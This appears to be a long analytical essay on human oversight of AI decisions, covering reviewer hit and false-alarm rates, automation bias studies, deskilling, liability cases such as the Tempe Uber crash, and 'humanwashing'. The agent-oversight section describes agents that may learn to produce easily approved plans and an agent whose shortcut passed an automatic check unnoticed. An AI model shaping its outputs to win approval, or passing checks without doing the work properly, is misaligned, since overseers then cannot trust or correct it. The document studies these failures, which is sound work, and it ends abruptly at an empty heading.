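There is good evidence that a human reviewer usually makes results worse when the AI is more accurate than the person and the person can overrule it on every case, which is a common situation. This supports removing the reviewer in that situation, but not from work that nobody has tried dividing differently between the person and the AI. Most of the evidence also concerns average scores.

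A referee raised this last objection to an early version of Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare errors with terrible consequences, which don't show up in an average. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, 5 of them disastrous, while a person with the AI makes 30, only 1 of them disastrous. The AI is more accurate, but if a disastrous error is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the AI's errors add up to 15 + 50 = 65 and the team's to 29 + 10 = 39. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and recommend performance measures that take account of how serious errors are. However, the objection supports keeping people involved only if they do catch the disastrous errors, and the average results are no evidence that they do.

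Supporters of people and AI deciding together cannot assume that two judges are better than one. If a company's results improve after its staff get an AI, that doesn't show that the staff add anything unless the company has also tested the AI alone. It has to repeat the test when the AI improves, because the advantage that people held in the successful studies was often small. For colitis, it was three percentage points, and one software update could erase it. Supporters have a stronger case where the law requires a doctor to decide, because the doctor then only has to do better with the AI than without it. Most studies find this improvement, called augmentation.

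They can also argue that many of the losses were avoidable. In the knee study, only the AI was right in 284 cases, and the doctors adopted its answer in 46 of them. If the doctors had adopted it in half of those cases and changed nothing else, they would have been right 83% of the time, compared with the AI's 80%. They could also have given up 49 of the 202 correct answers they had kept when the AI disagreed, without doing worse than the AI. The difficulty is getting doctors to accept more of the AI's correct advice without also accepting too many of its mistakes.

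## Whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

A reviewer can be a useful safety check even if she is less accurate than the AI. Software makes some mistakes that almost anyone would recognize, such as refusing credit to an adult because somebody mistyped her age, and it repeats them in every similar case. Suppose a fault causes an error in one case in a hundred, and a poor reviewer notices the error one time in five. After 1,000 cases she will have seen about ten of these errors, and the chance that she has noticed at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If she reports the fault and an engineer repairs it, the repair protects many people besides the one whose case she was reading. Average scores from experiments don't include this benefit, because nobody repairs the AI halfway through an experiment.

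### What catching an error takes

To stop a wrong output, a reviewer has to notice it, know the right answer, have time to check and have the authority to act. Some errors get through at each step, so a reviewer can do fairly well at every step and still fail to stop many of them. If she notices 80% of errors, knows the right answer for 90% of those, has time to check 90% of what remains and has the authority to act on 90% of the rest, she stops only 58% of all the errors.

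The EDPS gives examples of what happens when one of these is missing. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had little training on software that could push the plane's nose down, and struggled to override it before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Operators who do have that power may still hesitate because they fear the system will turn out to be right. Laws on meaningful review can require that reviewers have authority and even time, but can't ensure that they notice mistakes.

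### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer who catches most errors can still make the results worse by overturning correct outputs. Psychologists analyse this with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker have applied to human oversight. The reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that she catches, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of its correct outputs that she overturns.

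Suppose her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 4%, and the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. She corrects 30 errors but spoils 38 of the 950 right decisions, so the number right falls from 950 to 942. If the AI makes 100 errors instead, she corrects 60 and spoils 36, and the number right rises from 900 to 924. In general, her review raises the number right only if

h × e > f × (1 − e),

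where h is her hit rate, f her false-alarm rate and e the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. This reviewer breaks even when the AI is wrong 6.25% of the time. With only 50 errors, she can still do more good than harm if the errors she corrects are on average at least 1.3 times as bad as the ones she introduces (38 divided by 30).

A reviewer can also object more or less readily. Wrong outputs look more suspicious to her on average, but some right outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones, so she needs a threshold for how suspicious an output must look before she objects. With a lower threshold, she catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The table shows one reviewer at three thresholds, assuming her suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another for wrong ones. Her ability to tell them apart is the same in every row.

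| How readily she objects | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Number right, AI makes 50 errors | Number right, AI makes 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom | 37% | 1% | 959 | 928 |
| As in the example | 60% | 4% | 942 | 924 |
| Often | 84% | 16% | 840 | 840 |

An employer who simply urges reviewers to be more critical moves them down the table.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can involve either of two changes in a reviewer. She may look as closely as before but want stronger evidence before she objects. She then misses more errors but wrongly changes fewer correct answers, and with a good AI the results may improve. Or she may stop looking closely and get worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Counting only the errors people missed doesn't show which change occurred.

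Researchers first described the bias in aviation. The clearest medical experiment that Sánchez found is by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

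The gap is larger than the damage done by wrong advice, because the higher figures include the benefit of right advice. The simulated AI was also wrong on 30% of the later images, an error rate few hospitals would tolerate. Still, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got the right answer more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, so experience does protect people to some extent. Sánchez thinks fluent language models could plausibly strengthen the bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

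### When a good AI goes bad

Reviewers also have to catch errors when a reliable system breaks down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026) simulated such a breakdown. In the trial, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

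With the AI, the participants were right on 81.45% of the first ten sounds and 58.33% of the last ten. They would have done better on the first ten by copying the AI. In the later blocks, they rejected many of the AI's errors and did better than it did, but seeing those errors still left them less accurate than people who hadn't yet seen its answers.

A rough calculation gives the participants' hit and false-alarm rates. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten sounds, so their accuracy there, 58%, is also their hit rate. On the first ten, the AI was right in 432 of 480 cases and the participants in 391. If they also caught 58% of the AI's 48 errors there, they must have overturned about 69 of its right answers, a false-alarm rate of 16%. Reviewers with these rates improve the results only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

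After the experiment, only six of the 48 people reported that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. These figures are hard to interpret because no group worked with an AI that stayed reliable, so we don't know how many people would have reported a decline when there was none.

The decline was harder to notice than it sounds. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they disagree in 30% of cases, mostly because of her mistakes. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they disagree in 45% of cases. That means four or five disagreements in ten patients instead of three, but 450 in 1,000 patients instead of 300, which a simple count would reveal. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may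 be better able to detect malfunctions than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Overall, the two groups did about equally well, though Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to help. On the last ten sounds, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of the people who judged first stayed about as accurate throughout, but they became less confident in them. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly.

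It was reasonable for the doctors to defer to the AI, given what they knew. If a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, then when they disagree, the odds are 0.96 × 0.25 to 0.04 × 0.75, or 8 to 1, that the AI is right. But the published accuracy figure was out of date, so a hospital that advertises an AI's accuracy to its doctors should keep checking that the figure is still true.

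Real malfunctions will seldom cut an AI's accuracy from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice. A doctor at a bedside can examine the patient as well as listen to a recording, and the extra information might make errors easier to catch. The blocks always came in the same order, so it is unclear how much the mismatched pictures contributed to the results at the end.

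### Recommendations that discriminate

Some harmful outputs don't look wrong, even to a well-informed reviewer. Preferring a man to a woman may be justified in one case, and discrimination appears only when the same preference recurs across many cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals correct such discrimination in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, research for the European Commission.

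They first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" version used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left both out. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the two versions. The researchers warned those who had the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

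The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not for Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Putting a person in charge and warning that person did not prevent the AI's bias from affecting the applicants.

Yet these people hardly followed the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The EU Policy Lab (2024) first reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasized that they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one. Both descriptions are correct, because a slight influence on every choice can reverse a slight preference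 even if nobody trusts the machine very much. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

They also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices. The data support a weaker claim, that the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

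The experiment doesn't show what people overseeing an AI would do if correcting discrimination were their job. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the generic hiring model predicted this with 91% accuracy, against 85% for the fair one. Correcting the discrimination could therefore cost a participant money. Many real recruiters are in a similar position, and participants said in interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

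It is also hard to prove afterwards that automation bias affected a decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and people can disagree about what counts as fair. It concludes that expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof for now.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers might also lose the ability to catch errors if the AI does most of the work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to spot growths during colonoscopies. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months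 after.

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

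Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other things had changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have missed more, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if its earlier rate had been partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), gives several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

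The fall is also harder to explain because the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients on days with AI, compared with 28.4% before the software arrived. That gap could be chance. If it isn't, either the doctors' own performance had dropped by more than the software made up for, or something unrelated to AI had lowered the rate on all days. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be more a change in attention than a loss of skill, and three months does seem a short time to forget how to do something they had practised for decades.

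*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion. The study followed doctors at one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and found no sign of deskilling, which the editorial calls "a reassuring signal". Results from one hospital can't settle the matter either, but this study is a better test because it ran for three years rather than three months.

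In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports on a much larger American study, in which AI raised detection across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, whatever the doctor's skill. This helps patients as long as the software works. The study doesn't show how well the same doctors would do if the software failed, which is when a hospital would need them as a safety check.

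### Watching an AI agent at work

An AI agent turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with other software, for example by running code or editing files. Its user has to judge a long series of actions as well as the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this work makes people worse at it, or in their words that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument can be put in four steps:

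1. Agents produce more than people can follow, and keep asking for permission, so users start to approve without reading.
2. People who only approve get less practice at the task itself, and gradually lose the skill they need to judge it.
3. If developers train agents on these approvals, the agents learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.
4. Oversight therefore gets worse as agents become more capable, unless developers and employers design the work to prevent it.

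The second step restates one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies, for which they are out of practice.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. It consists of programmers' own accounts of their boredom and studies of other tools, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to measure how many of an agent's errors the same people catch in their first week and again after several months, and compare them with people who did the work themselves. The third step is a prediction about training, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They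 reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The first point is stronger, because fast change could also make agents need less correction.

The most concrete evidence about agents comes from *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a field study of a computational biology laboratory. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps, and they called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A reviewer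 who saw only the answer could not have caught the mistake, and the same shortcut might have given a wrong answer on the next set of flies.

Going through an AI's steps takes time. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that had to work out which two American presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, longer than most people would need to answer the question themselves.

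One of the laboratory's scientists had an easier way to check another task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. He plotted the movement of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, he knew something was wrong. But he couldn't catch every mistake this way. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a frame while the plot still looks normal.

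Passi and Singh did not count how many errors people caught or missed, so their cases show how oversight can fail but not how often. Also, the scientists were testing agents and had time to examine the records afterwards, while someone who uses an agent to save time has less reason to do so.

### Testing the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not improve accuracy and coincided with worse results when the AI was always wrong, which is evidence against relying on this practice. It may still be worth doing because it leaves a record of the reviewer's own view, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest it could help preserve the reviewer's skill.

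Explanations have not helped much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, but the difference could be due to chance.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, lists measures for EU institutions, including a maximum workload for each shift and rest periods after demanding decisions. Somebody with 18 seconds per case needs more time, but time alone isn't enough. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, and most still didn't notice the decline. The Polish study may indirectly support smaller caseloads. If the doctors found fewer adenomas because of heavier workloads rather than the AI, the study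 is evidence that busy people miss more.

The checklist also recommends planting errors for reviewers to find, as long as this harms nobody. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. The checklist gives no evidence that planting errors keeps people alert, but it does let an employer measure what share of them reviewers catch. The employer can't do this with real errors because it can't count the ones everyone missed. If review times fall while approvals stay constant, the reviewer may be tired or the AI may have improved, and planted errors can help the employer tell which.

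An employer would need to plant a lot of errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones will also make her look better than she is. Above all, the employer has to count false alarms as well as hits, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The checklist suggests tracking both the error detection rate and how often people override the system. With these two figures and the AI's error rate, an employer can work out the false alarms. Rewarding either figure by itself would encourage the needless objections in the bottom row of the table.

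For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS wants more than one person to review each case independently. The benefit depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right, and two reviewers each catch 60% of its errors and wrongly overturn 4% of its correct decisions. If either reviewer can overturn the AI, they catch 84% of its errors, but the number of correct decisions falls to about 918. If both must agree to overturn it, they catch only 36% of its errors, but the number of correct decisions rises to about 966. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic for two people looking at the same AI output.

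Another item is "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system without fear of punishment when she suspects a wider fault. This makes use of the reviewer's main advantage, which is that she can expose a fault the software would otherwise repeat. Only one participant in eight noticed without a prompt that the heart-sound AI was failing. But if 20 doctors in a hospital used it and each had the same chance of noticing, there would be a 93% chance that at least one would notice. The hospital would then have to take that doctor's report seriously, even if the other 19 had seen nothing wrong.

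The EDPS warns that oversight is no "silver bullet", and that nobody should deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. That advice is sound, but it means reviewers will mostly work with systems that are seldom wrong, where overruling outputs on their own judgement is most likely to do harm. With such systems, it makes more sense to let a reviewer send doubtful cases to a second person, and to halt the system if doubts accumulate, than to encourage her to overrule it alone.

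## Whether a human signature puts responsibility in the right place

When a reviewer misses an error, the decision still carries her name. Supporters of named deciders see this as an advantage because a patient or rejected claimant has somebody to question and, if necessary, sue, and because a person who expects questions has a reason to be careful. Critics reply that the name often belongs to whoever was closest to the machine, while the people who bought it, configured it and set her caseload escape notice. The dispute is over whether the right person takes the blame, unlike in a responsibility gap, where nobody does.

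### The nearest person

The critics have in mind what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. Elish points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for this, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the backup pumps. This made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

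Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are most likely to be blamed in the first days after an accident, before anyone has examined the software.

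Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A fatal crash in Arizona shows how the law treated a similar case.

### What happened in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo running the company's experimental driving software, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was a human on the loop, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

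| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause, with no braking and no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still pausing | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
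| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Braking as hard as it could, the Volvo could have stopped in about 21 metres. Uber did not let its software brake that hard, and had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

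Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout, though her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez had enough control to save Herzberg's life, so she only partly fits Elish's definition.

But Uber had made this kind of failure likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the staff in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. It seldom used the cameras to check on drivers, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. People are very poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of this kind of monitoring. It concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure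 to monitor the road and the system. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB does not assign blame, so that fell to prosecutors. Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, took over the charging decision because the local office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and did not explain why. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor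 told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer said a crash had been bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car.

Both were right, so it is troubling that only one of the two parties faced a criminal charge. Punishing Vasquez may make other safety drivers more attentive, but it could not put a second person in the car or remove the one-second pause. Uber made both changes after the crash and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds.

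### Blamed for either choice

Even an attentive doctor can end up in a similar position. Suppose her hospital's AI recommends an unusual dose of a drug. If she follows the advice and the patient is harmed, a lawyer will ask why she departed from standard care. If she gives the standard dose and the patient is harmed, the lawyer will ask why she ignored the hospital's tool.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as high, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the doctor's decision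 harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 248 German doctors and 1,358 German adults. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts and don't use juries in these cases. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

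| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, mock jurors gave a doctor who chose the standard dose a score of 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, although the treatment was identical. The AI's agreement also raised the score for the unusual dose by 1.22 points. Choosing the standard dose over the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68, so these jurors cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether she had followed medical custom. In the 2023 American sample, both effects were much smaller, at 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for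 following custom.

When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no protection. Rejecting it scored slightly worse than accepting it in 2020, and Tacconelli and colleagues found the two choices statistically equivalent in the later samples. When the AI recommended standard care, all four groups judged it more reasonable to accept the advice. A doctor who suspects that routine advice is wrong for her patient therefore has a legal reason to follow it, in addition to any automation bias. Tobia and colleagues point out that she should also consider how likely the advice is to cause harm, because she is unlikely to face a lawsuit over a patient who recovers.

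Participants gave ratings rather than verdicts, and they did so without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating. Nearly all the average ratings were above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to find even the less popular choices reasonable. They judged only the doctor, so the experiments can't show how much blame jurors would move to the hospital or the software company if they could.

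### What the signer knew and could do

To avoid blaming whoever is nearest, a court can ask what that person could control. Under fault-based liability, a person pays for a harm only if she was at fault and her fault caused it. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar who compares Spain and France, proposes four conditions for effective control over a decision made with AI: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and the power to intervene. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) explains that the court should also ask whether the person used that control. Records of the process help to prove all this but are not a further condition.

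Vasquez could see the road, knew from her training that the software had limits, and could take over by touching the brake, so she probably met all four conditions and failed to use her control. Nevada's benefits referees would have the power to refuse the AI's ruling, but might lack the information and understanding to know when they should.

A victim who proves that oversight was poor must still show that it caused the harm. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of *loss of chance*, which compensates people for a lost opportunity to avoid harm. Suppose a reviewer signs off on an AI system's error without looking, and the error costs a claimant €10,000. If careful reviewers catch 60% of such errors, the claimant lost a 60% chance of avoiding the harm, and a court could award €6,000. The court would need evidence of how often reviewers catch errors, which few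 organizations collect.

If the signer lacked control, Silva Urdaneta would have the court find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, such as the workload or on-screen warnings, rather than automatically hold the developer or the deployer liable. Contracts can make this harder. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers, developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often in a worse position to identify risks.

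British public law offers another approach when the signer is an official. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (not the Huq who doubts there should be a right to a human decision), starts from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils. The education minister ordered it to drop the plan because he doubted it could select pupils in time, especially if teachers refused to help. The courts ruled against him. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

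Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI's recommendation must inquire into the system as well as the case. Suppose a council officer refuses a family emergency housing because software rates their risk of homelessness as low. Even if she read their file with care, the refusal could be unlawful if nobody at the council has checked whether the software works for families like theirs. The legal responsibility lies with the council, so this argument doesn't make the officer take the blame for the system's failures.

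The duty is limited, however. In a 2014 case, the High Court held that the authority should mainly decide for itself how much to inquire, and that judges should step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought those inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig therefore wants stricter review where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Samiul Huq thinks the present test can cope, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is not to know whether the system works. His argument is plausible for a council that has done no checks. But a council that has read the vendor's brochure and a short test report might well satisfy a deferential judge, and Craig's stricter review would then make a difference.

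### Evidence before the signature

All these tests apply after somebody has made a bad decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that governments should act earlier. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they depend on people being able to do it, when the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies also do harm, because an agency can answer doubts about a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official if something goes wrong. Green writes that these policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms", a passage quoted in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026).

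He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Nevada, for example, would have had to test whether referees can catch the AI's mistakes in five minutes before relying on them to do so.

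One can object that a weak reviewer is still better than none for the person affected. Without a reviewer, a claimant with an unusual problem may find nobody who can listen and reverse the decision. A strict demand for evidence might also remove reviewers who are useful only in rare cases, because their value would hardly show up in a trial.

This is a good reason to give people a human to appeal to, but a weaker reason to have a human sign every decision beforehand. In Britain, a claimant can even lose her Article 22C rights if the official who signs was meaningfully involved in the decision. Green's proposal also needn't leave her with a decision made by a machine alone, because an agency that can't show its oversight works can't adopt the algorithm, and its staff go on deciding as before. The drawback is that a slow or unfair human process may last longer.

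### Signing by the thousand

Wilson and colleagues use the term *humanwashing* for the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safer than it is, much as a polluting company might advertise its green credentials. They recommend asking whether the person takes part in training or in decisions, what effect she is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. If she takes part in decisions and has no evident effect, they say, the label is probably humanwashing.

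In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx flagged treatments that didn't match the diagnoses Cigna would pay to treat with them, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

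The figures come from internal company documents that ProPublica obtained, not from a court's findings. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, cheap procedures. It also said that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment. Patients sued in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had illegally refused claims without a proper medical review. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, which means the patients had described a possible legal wrong but had not proved it. The documents also do not show how many of the refusals were mistaken, since a doctor who read the whole file might often have refused payment too.

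If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, the signatures can't have added much medical judgement, and Cigna meets Wilson and colleagues' description whether or not PxDx counts as AI. This doesn't show that the company meant to mislead anyone. The doctors share the responsibility, because they could have opened the files, but Cigna built the process that let them refuse claims in batches. A patient who learns that a doctor refused her claim will naturally assume that the doctor read it, and may pay the bill instead of appealing.

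## Whether AI can take over its own training and debugging

People who build AI can also end up approving work they haven't read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes most of the company's code and that human reviewers can no longer keep up. If AI could review the code too, people might have little left to do in the part of the work where they once seemed hardest to replace. But people also judge which outputs are good, find out why a model misbehaves, choose what to build and decide whether it is ready. AI has taken over some of these tasks much more than others.

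### Principles in place of judges

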